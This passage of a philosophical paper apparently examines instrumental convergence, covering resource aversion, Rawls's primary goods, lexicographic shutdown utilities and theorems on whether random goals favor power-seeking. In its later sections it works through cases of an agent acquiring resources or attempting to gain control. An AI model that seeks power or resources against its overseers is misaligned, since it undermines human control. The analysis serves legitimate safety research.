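When Alice halves her holding from 20 to 10, the price of her good rises eightfold, so her remaining units are worth four times as much as her original holding. She gains at Bob's expense, and every utility function that increases with both goods ranks her new bundle above the old one. Suppose all her admissible functions are of this kind, and she starts with 10 units and is offered 10 more. The maximality rule then excludes accepting them, provided that she cannot discard the extra units before trading and that both traders would still trade as the formula describes. These functions do not all rank starting with 10 units and starting with 5 in the same order, because starting with 10 gives her (5, 5), which has more of her own good, and starting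 with 5 gives her (4, 8), which has more of Bob's.

Alice has to put her extra units beyond her own reach, much as Schelling's buyer does with the bet, and not just leave them at home. If the two goods traded one for one and she still had 20 units, she would want to sell 10 of them instead of 5, and the extra supply would bring the price down again. Her gain also depends on being a large part of the market. With a thousand traders like Alice and a thousand like Bob, one Alice who destroyed half her stock would barely change the price and would end up with less of both goods.

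## Utilities that count holding resources as bad

Alice destroys part of her stock only because a large stock lowers the price. An agent's goals can also make holding a resource bad in itself. A hermit may want few possessions, and a robot's designers may prefer that it not collect equipment. The effect on dominance depends on whether an admissible utility function stops rising as the agent's holdings grow, penalizes what the agent holds at the end, or penalizes ever having held or sought the resource. We again assume that the agent uses a resource according to the same utility function we use to value it.

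### When more brings no further gain

A utility function is satiated when further gains no longer raise its score. Suppose one function gives a point for each of the first eight plots mapped and nothing for any after that. The robot can already map ten plots with its 10 units of energy, so this function scores 8 with or without the battery. If the plot count is also admissible, taking the battery gains 4 points under the plot count and nothing under the satiated function. The robot must then take the battery under weak dominance but may leave it under strong dominance.

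A satiated function is unaffected by some drawbacks and very sensitive to others. If the robot uses 5 units of energy to fetch a battery that holds 4, it ends up with 9 units. The plot count falls from 10 to 9, but the satiated function's value stays at 8. Because the battery doesn't raise that value, however, even a one-in-a-million chance of a breakdown, or a tiny penalty for carrying a battery, makes taking it optional under weak dominance too.

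### Penalties for holding and for having held

Suppose a utility function counts mapped plots but deducts 6 points if the robot is carrying the battery when the day ends. With free disposal, the robot can use up the battery and then drop it without losing points, so it can map 14 plots and avoid the penalty. If the battery cannot be removed, the robot scores 14 − 6 = 8 with it and 10 without it.

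Another function deducts 6 points if the robot has ever carried the battery, even if the robot later drops it. Such a function is possible only if outcomes are fine enough to record whether the robot ever carried the battery.

| Utility function | Gain if the robot can drop the battery after use | Gain if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One point per plot | 4 | 4 |
| One point per plot, up to eight | 0 | 0 |
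| One point per plot, minus 6 for carrying the battery at the end of the day | 4 | −2 |
| One point per plot, minus 6 for ever carrying the battery | −2 | −2 |

Free disposal protects the robot less well if its goals are still indeterminate in the evening. Once it has mapped 14 plots, dropping the battery doesn't change the plot count. Strong dominance therefore lets it keep the battery, in which case it scores 8 under the function that penalizes holding one. Weak dominance would require it to drop the battery.

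A penalty for seeking a resource differs from a penalty for holding one. If the robot spends an hour looking for a battery and finds nothing, only the penalty for seeking applies. If an engineer installs a battery overnight without being asked, only the penalty for holding applies. Discarding the battery doesn't remove a penalty of either kind that the robot has already incurred.

### One averse function among several

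Suppose the utility set contains the plot count and the function that deducts 6 points for ever carrying the battery. Taking the battery gains 4 points under the plot count and loses 2 under the second function, so the robot may take it or leave it. Including the second function means the robot is no longer required to take the battery, but taking it remains permissible as long as it scores higher under the plot count. The robot must decline only if declining scores higher under every function in the set.

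An agent whose only utility function is the averse one must leave the battery. So must an agent that averages the two functions, if it gives the averse one enough weight. With weight a on the averse function and 1 − a on the plot count, taking the battery gains 4 − 6a points, so the agent must take it if a is below two-thirds and leave it if a is above two-thirds. We therefore cannot conclude that an agent will turn down resources just because its goals include some dislike of holding them.

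The size of the penalty also matters. If the averse function deducted only 3 points, taking the battery would still gain 1 point under it, and the robot would have to take the battery. If the set instead consisted of the satiated function and the averse function with its 6-point penalty, the gains would be 0 and −2. Weak dominance would then rule out taking the battery, but strong dominance would permit it.

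### Options that are a burden to have

Some agents would rather not have an option even if they would never use it. Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, describes a well-known model of such agents by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. The agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Each item p has a long-run utility u(p) and a temptation utility v(p), and the value of a menu A is

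W(A) = the maximum over p in A of [u(p) + v(p)] − the maximum over q in A of v(q).

The agent will pick the item with the highest sum of the two utilities. The last term subtracts the temptation utility of the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not the agent picks it. Dean's example is a diner with these utilities:

| Item | Long-run utility | Temptation utility |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 |
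| Fish | 2 | 1 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 |

A menu with only salad is worth 4 + 0 − 0 = 4. If the restaurant adds the burger, the diner will eat it, because its total of 5 is higher than the salad's total of 4, and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If the restaurant adds fish instead, the diner will still eat the salad, but the menu is worth only 4 − 1 = 3, because resisting the fish takes away one point.

The theorem that extra options never lower the best achievable score does not apply here, because this diner values a salad less when a burger is also available. In the model, temptation affects the choice from a menu but not the choice between menus. A diner who could dispose of the burger option before going to the restaurant would therefore lose nothing from the longer menu, but disposing of it at the table would be too late.

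Declining an option can also backfire. Dean describes a diner for whom salad has a long-run utility of 5. The burger's temptation utility is 9, but the diner believes it is 5. This diner would agree to a $2 fine for eating the burger, expecting that to be a sufficient deterrent. But the diner still prefers the burger with the fine to the salad, by 6 to 5, and gets a long-run utility of −1. Eating the burger without the agreement would have given 1.

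*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) considers a different reason to dislike larger menus: having to choose between incomparable options is unpleasant in itself. The paper mentions the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to decide which of her two children will live. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a menu that combines two others is never worse than both, but for someone who dislikes facing incomparable options, a menu with two such options can be worse than either option alone.

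Arlegi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this aversion. In the intrinsic form, a new option makes a menu worse if the agent cannot compare it with some option already there. In the instrumental form, a new option makes a menu better if it beats one of the menu's undominated options. Suppose the robot has its usual plans for 10 units of energy and gains a new plan, (12, 2). The robot cannot compare this plan with (0, 10), so a robot with the intrinsic aversion would rather not have it. But (12, 2) beats (10, 0), so a robot with the instrumental aversion would welcome it. If the utility set contains one function that reflects the intrinsic aversion and another that depends only on the number of plots, gaining the new plan is optional.

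### Rawls's primary goods

Long before the debate about artificial agents, political philosophers argued over whether people with different aims would all want more resources. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, their talents or what they want from life. To give them a basis for choosing, Rawls assumes that they prefer more primary goods to fewer. Primary goods are things he considered useful whatever else a person wants, including rights and liberties, opportunities, and income and wealth.

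Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that this assumption requires that nobody has a preference that conflicts with having more primary goods and outweighs the desire for them. If we treat each possible plan of life as an admissible utility function, Rawls needs every such function to rank having more primary goods at least as high as having less.

Adina Schwartz challenged this in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). According to Adrian Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz argued that Rawls's assumption would help produce a society based on a preference for more wealth, which would be unacceptable to someone who turned out to be a socialist. Thomas Nagel objected the same year that primary goods favor individualistic aims over aims that depend on certain relationships between people.

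Rawls allows that some people may not want more of these goods, "for religious or other reasons". He argues that it is still rational for people behind the veil of ignorance to assume they will want more, because they are "not compelled to accept more if they do not wish to".

How well Rawls's reply works depends on why a person objects to wealth. Someone who simply has enough can ignore any extra. Someone who objects to being rich at the end of life can give the money away, if they can do so without loss. Giving it away doesn't help someone who objects to ever having owned a fortune, but that person can refuse it and so never acquire it. The reply therefore supports the claim that being offered more is never worse, but leaves open whether having more can be worse. In the robot's case, a utility function averse to holding resources may rank finding a battery and leaving it as high as never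 finding one, but rank taking it lower.

Even an offer can harm someone who finds it painful to refuse, like the diner who has to resist the fish. A person who objects to seeking wealth avoids harm only if getting the offer required no search.

The reply is weakest against Schwartz's own example. A socialist who turns down a higher income still lives in a society where other people pursue theirs. She objects to how the whole society works, and her refusal does not change that. Kis makes a related point against the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who argued that communal ways of life can flourish in an individualistic society if enough people freely join them. Kis replies that joining a communal project within such a society may bring disadvantages that would be largely absent if the whole society were communal. People who decline to join have therefore not shown that they would reject a communal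 society.

Rawls answered critics in a 1975 article. As Rodewald (1985) reports in *Does Liberalism Rest on a Mistake?*, Rawls said the assumption applies only to the people behind the veil, who are to deliberate "as if" they prefer more primary goods. He added that the critics had not shown the resulting principles would be unfair to anyone in practice. Rodewald agrees with this, but thinks it false that all rational people prefer more primary goods. He argues that the assumption leaves Rawls's principles indeterminate when the interests of individualistic people conflict with those of people who care most about their relations with others.

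In his 1975 answer, Rawls gives up the argument from unanimity. If people behind the veil only deliberate as if they want more, we cannot infer from their agreement whether every plan of life benefits from more. In the terms used for the robot, Rawls has restricted the utility set by assumption. This may be a reasonable way to choose fair principles, but it would be a poor way to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

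Another defense, from Allen Buchanan, is that any of us might be wrong about what is worth wanting, so it is rational to keep resources that would let us act on a new view. Wealth is especially useful for this because it can serve almost any aim. Kis responds with the example of an ascetic who thinks that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is to work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits that they might become a hedonist one day, but saving for that possibility would mean failing to live by their current convictions.

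The example is a good answer to Buchanan, since the ascetic has a strong reason not to keep wealth. But the ascetic could still use wealth, because a higher income would allow larger gifts. The ascetic is like the robot that loses points only for carrying the battery at the end of the day. Both gain from acquiring a resource as long as they can pass it on.

### Building in an aversion

Designers who do not want a robot to collect batteries could add a utility function that penalizes holding them to the admissible set. If the robot's other functions stayed the same, this would only make collecting batteries optional. To make the robot leave batteries alone, the designers would have to put the penalty into every function and make it larger than any possible gain.

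Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon examine a similar problem about shutdown instructions in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Suppose an agent gets a fixed bonus for obeying. The bonus works for a single task if it exceeds anything the agent could gain by disobeying. But gains from several tasks add up, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. An infinite bonus would not work either, because infinity plus 3 points equals infinity plus 5 points, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of obeying from a bad one.

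Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues describe this as giving obedience lexical priority over the task, and note that such priority can be combined with incomplete preferences.

The same approach could apply to batteries. A lexical rule would rank outcomes first by whether the robot left the battery alone, and only then by the number of plots or samples. The next table compares this rule with a 6-point penalty for taking the battery. The robot's utility set contains one function based on plots and one based on samples.

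| Design | Battery of 4 units | Battery of 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in one function | Permitted | Required |
| Penalty in both functions | Ruled out | Required |
| Lexical rule in one function | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lexical rule in both functions | Ruled out | Ruled out |

A lexical rule against holding resources works for a battery of any size, whereas a penalty fails once the battery is big enough. The robot has to leave the battery only if both utility functions include a lexical rule.

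Lexical rules are hard to apply when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. Similarly, if each trip to map a plot carried a one-in-a-million risk of hooking a battery, a robot that put avoiding batteries first would stay where it was instead of mapping the plot.

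They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is fairly clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. A rule against acquiring resources is much less clear, because the robot needs some energy to do its work and the designers would have to say whether recharging, saving a map or borrowing a tool counts as acquiring a resource. A narrow rule, such as one against taking batteries from relay stations, would be easier to follow but would leave other acquisitions unrestricted.

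Designers could instead keep the averse function as one member of the set and have the robot consult a human whenever its functions disagree. Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human who has several utility functions. The human approves an action only if it is better than doing nothing, so the human will refuse if one of those functions penalizes taking the battery heavily enough.

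Deferring to a fully rational human is provably never dominated, so the robot is permitted to defer, but its designers would need a further rule to make it do so. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is always dominated. Deferring therefore works best when the robot remains unsure what the human wants.

### Is aversion as likely as attraction?

Tarsney accepts that we can never be certain an agent will acquire resources, because it might be averse to doing so. But an agent might also be attracted to power for its own sake, and Tarsney suggests that if we are truly ignorant of its goals, we should consider attraction and aversion equally likely. If so, agents might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, though Tarsney leaves a full investigation to future work.

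When an agent has a set of utility functions, one that counts holding a resource as good does not cancel one that counts it as bad. If one function adds 6 points for taking the battery and another deducts 6, the gains from taking it are 10 and −2, and the robot may still leave it. Tarsney's suggestion instead concerns an observer trying to predict an agent with a single unknown function.

To apply the suggestion to such an observer, suppose the battery is worth 4 points for its energy, plus or minus some amount for the act of taking it. If this amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6, the robot will take the battery whenever the amount is above −4, which has a probability of 83 percent. If the range is −60 to 60, the probability is only 53 percent. The energy always makes taking the battery more likely than leaving it, but only slightly more likely when the robot might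 care strongly about the act itself.

The assumption of equal likelihood is also justified only if the observer has no evidence favoring attraction or aversion. An observer who learns that the designers penalized the robot for taking batteries during training has reason to think aversion more likely.

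## From every utility to most utilities

When only some utility functions favor taking the battery, an observer may still be able to make the weaker claim that a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to favor acquiring resources. This claim describes the observer's uncertainty about an agent that has one unknown function. It does not determine what an agent with indeterminate goals should choose, because the maximality rule does not weigh options by how many admissible functions favor them. If nine admissible functions rank taking the battery higher and one ranks leaving it higher, the robot may do either.

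Counting the functions that favor each option would not mean much anyway, because the count can change while the robot's preferences stay the same. If the set contains the plot count and the function that deducts 6 points for ever carrying the battery, adding a hundred weighted averages of the two changes none of the robot's preferences. But depending on the weights, nearly all the functions could then favor taking the battery, or nearly all could favor leaving it. To say what "most" functions favor, the observer needs a probability distribution over them.

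### Drawing a utility function at random

As before, Tarsney requires the distribution to be symmetric (treating all outcomes alike), regular (ruling out no region of utility functions) and almost surely non-uniform (giving zero probability to functions that value every outcome equally). The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. A random agent maximizes a utility function drawn from this distribution and breaks ties at random.

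A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Ranking positions by inclusion is strictly convergent, and ranking them by interiority is absolutely convergent, but real options are rarely related in either way.

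Tarsney therefore also compares option sets after relabeling their outcomes. Suppose the robot currently has a 60 percent chance of a sample, a 20 percent chance of a map and a 20 percent chance of a breakdown. A new tool would swap the chances of a sample and a map. Neither option set contains the other, but they match if we swap the labels "sample" and "map". A utility function drawn from a symmetric distribution is as likely to rank samples above maps as the reverse, so the robot is as likely to take the tool as to decline it.

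Proposition 3 covers positions whose option sets contain a relabeled copy of another position's option set. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set, but the odds can be even. For example, if the tool also let the robot move another 10 percentage points from samples to maps, the odds would remain even, because this option helps only under utility functions that rank maps above samples, and the tool was already the better choice under those functions.

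Under Proposition 4, the ranking is strictly convergent if the relabeled copy lies in the interior of the larger set. Suppose the tool instead lets the robot shift 5 percentage points from any outcome to any other. The tool is then better whenever maps rank above samples, and also when samples rank above maps by less than an eighth of the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a random agent takes the tool about 54 percent of the time. The ranking is not absolutely convergent, because under a utility function that assigns value only to samples, the robot scores 0.6 without the tool and at most 0.25 with it.

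### Why no ranking by power is complete

These rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Proposition 5 shows that no better definition of power can fix this. Suppose the robot's day can end in four ways, and it must choose between two devices. A filter lets the robot remove any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A booster lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected utility each device offers to two kinds of agent.

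| Agent | Utilities of the four outcomes | Filter | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants to reach the one good outcome. An observer could be almost certain that an agent is easy to please without knowing which outcome it dislikes. If the observer gives a tiny probability to all other non-uniform functions, the distribution meets Tarsney's three conditions, and a random agent almost certainly picks the filter. Under a similar distribution for hard-to-please agents, a random agent almost certainly picks the booster. Any complete ranking must place one device at least as high as the other, so it would lead to a wrong prediction under one of these distributions.

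One natural measure of power is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. Both devices score 31/48 on this measure, so we can't use it to predict which one an agent will pick. The filter is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest. The choice therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which ignorance about the agent's goals does not determine.

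### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow makes different assumptions about the random draw. The observer expects every world to satisfy the agent's desires equally well, and thinks each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Learning how much the agent likes one world also gives the observer no information about how much it likes the others.

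Under these assumptions, Gallow's Proposition 3 shows that if two acts have different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. If we flip every desire around its expected value, so that a world 2 points above average becomes 2 points below, the ranking of the two acts reverses. The flipped desires are exactly as likely as the original ones, so the two rankings are equally likely.

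With three or more acts, even odds within each pair do not imply that every act is equally likely to be best. For Proposition 4, Gallow assumes that the desires for all worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution and that no two acts can lead to the same world. The standard deviation of the expected utility of act A is then proportional to

√[P_A(W₁)² + P_A(W₂)² + …],

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent chooses A. The square root is 1 if A leads to one world for certain and 1/2 if it could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. An act that leaves less to chance averages over fewer worlds, so its expected utility is more often extreme. Suppose an agent can choose one act with a certain result or either of two acts that each have four equally likely results. The certain act is best about 40 percent of the time, and each of the others about 30 percent.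 The certain act is also the most likely to be worst.

By Proposition 5, if no two of n acts can lead to the same world, each act has a probability of at least (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. Beating one rival is evidence that an act's expected utility is high, so its chance of beating the next rival is still at least one half. The minimum is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four, but only about 0.2 percent for ten.

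Gallow sees no general link between leaving less to chance and gathering resources. Better technology or greater intelligence may make an agent's future harder to predict, which would count slightly against pursuing them. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

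### A tilt towards more choices later

An agent with random desires is also more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices. In an example from Gallow, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and the desires for them are independent draws from one distribution, the first prize is the favorite 20 percent of the time, so the agent waits on the first day 80 percent of the time. This holds for a resolute agent because four of the five possible plans begin with waiting, and for a sophisticated agent because it compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

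Gallow denies that this is a bias towards resources, though it may sound like one. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so random desires tend to favor playing, even though this endangers the agent's life. Eliminating other agents might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because dealing with others forces it to make decisions.

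The free battery gives the robot more choices, with 120 possible plans instead of 66. But a battery that could power only one fixed task would add energy without adding choices, and the tilt would disappear.

### Why the two authors differ

Tarsney allows different acts to lead to the same outcome, while Gallow assumes that each act has its own outcomes. The free battery example shows how much this difference matters. The next table assumes that the utilities of all outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and that the robot will use its utility function to choose a plan.

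| What an outcome records | Battery better | Tie | Battery worse | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots and samples | 45% | 55% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Also whether the robot took the battery | 65% | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Also which of two routes home it used, if it left the battery | 48% | 0% | 52% | 48% |

In the first row, 66 of the 120 outcomes are available either way, so taking the battery either helps or makes no difference. In the second row, 120 of the 186 separate outcomes involve taking the battery. The third row doubles the number of outcomes without the battery to 132, which is enough to shift the balance in favor of leaving it.

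Tarsney's Proposition 3 still applies in the second row, because we can relabel the 66 outcomes without the battery as 66 of those with it. The two authors' results are therefore compatible, but the prediction depends on how finely we describe outcomes. According to *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, there is no convergence when outcomes are complete records of an agent's actions and observations. If the robot can issue the same commands with or without the battery, and each command has a predictable result, there are as many such records with the battery as without it.

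Gallow and Tarsney also allow different distributions. Gallow's assumptions exclude a population made up mostly of easily pleased agents, because flipping their desires would make them hard to please. Under those assumptions, the filter and the booster have even odds. Tarsney allows lopsided distributions, so no complete ranking works for all of them.

In an online exchange about *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of Gallow's paper, a reader objected that the paper's models contain nothing like gathering resources. The reader proposed a world described by a thousand numbers that change over a million steps, in which an agent can use early steps to gain more control over later ones. The reader expected the vast majority of random utility functions over whole histories to favor gaining control early.

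Gallow was not at all confident of this. More plans begin with gaining control, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger. This caution is reasonable, because leaving more to chance can offset the advantage of having more plans. If the plans' expected utilities are independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. If leaving more to chance reduced the standard deviation of each of the 1,000 plans' expected utilities by a quarter, the advantage of having ten times as many plans would disappear.

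### From a random draw to a real agent

Even if a clear majority of utility functions favor an action, we may learn little from this about a particular agent. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes two readings of the claim by Turner and colleagues that most reward functions favor keeping options open. Thorstad argues that the claim is irrelevant if it is about how a given agent will choose. The agent maximizes its own expected reward, which already reflects any uncertainty about what is rewarding, so it has no reason to consider how it would choose if the rewards were rearranged.

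The other reading is that the agent could easily have ended up with different goals. This is a claim about designers and training, and it needs separate evidence. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of ways to rearrange a decent person's values that would favor a crime from half to three-quarters, but it does not make a decent person more likely to commit one.

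Thorstad also objects that the theorems use a simple model of thought, borrowed from basic reinforcement learning, to describe agents able to overpower humanity, and that an agent may seek some power without seeking enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the second point, observing that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They regard the exact force of convergence arguments as unsettled.

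Tarsney's 2025 paper answers part of this criticism by replacing the earlier theorems' assumptions about rewards and environments with an arbitrary utility function over final outcomes and any finite decision tree. But Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble a random draw, and accepts that such systems might predictably be disinclined to seek power. Thorstad argues in a 2026 paper that a count of value functions can predict an agent's behavior only with assumptions about how the agent learns and was trained. This seems right and is consistent with Tarsney's propositions. A random draw can represent what an observer believes before seeing any evidence, and evidence about training should then change the odds.

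How high the odds must be to warrant concern depends on the stakes. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

### Near-absolute power

The difference between "most" and "every" utility function shrinks as the available power grows. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position under every utility function, and Tarsney adds that the best achievable expected utility changes continuously with the option set. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is therefore almost as attractive as absolute power.

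To see the difference shrink, suppose again that a sample, a map and a breakdown are equally likely if the robot does nothing. It can try to gain control over the result, with a 20 percent chance of failing. If it succeeds, it has probability q of bringing about the outcome it chooses. Assume, conservatively, that a failure at either step gives the robot the outcome its utility function ranks lowest. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, seeking control has expected utility 0.8q, and doing nothing has expected utility (1 + m)/3, where m is the utility of the middle outcome. If the original utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

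| Control if the attempt succeeds (q) | Share of utility functions that favor the attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |

When q exceeds five-sixths, every non-constant function favors the attempt, so the distribution of functions no longer matters. A robot with any set of such functions must then make the attempt if it will settle on one of them before using its control. At 80 percent control (q = 0.8), 92 percent of random functions favor the attempt, but it is permitted rather than required if the set includes both functions that favor it and functions that oppose it.

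The table leaves out functions that penalize seeking control itself. Other agents may also keep the robot from reaching the bottom rows. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so each has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one of them could guarantee a topping only if the others could not block it.
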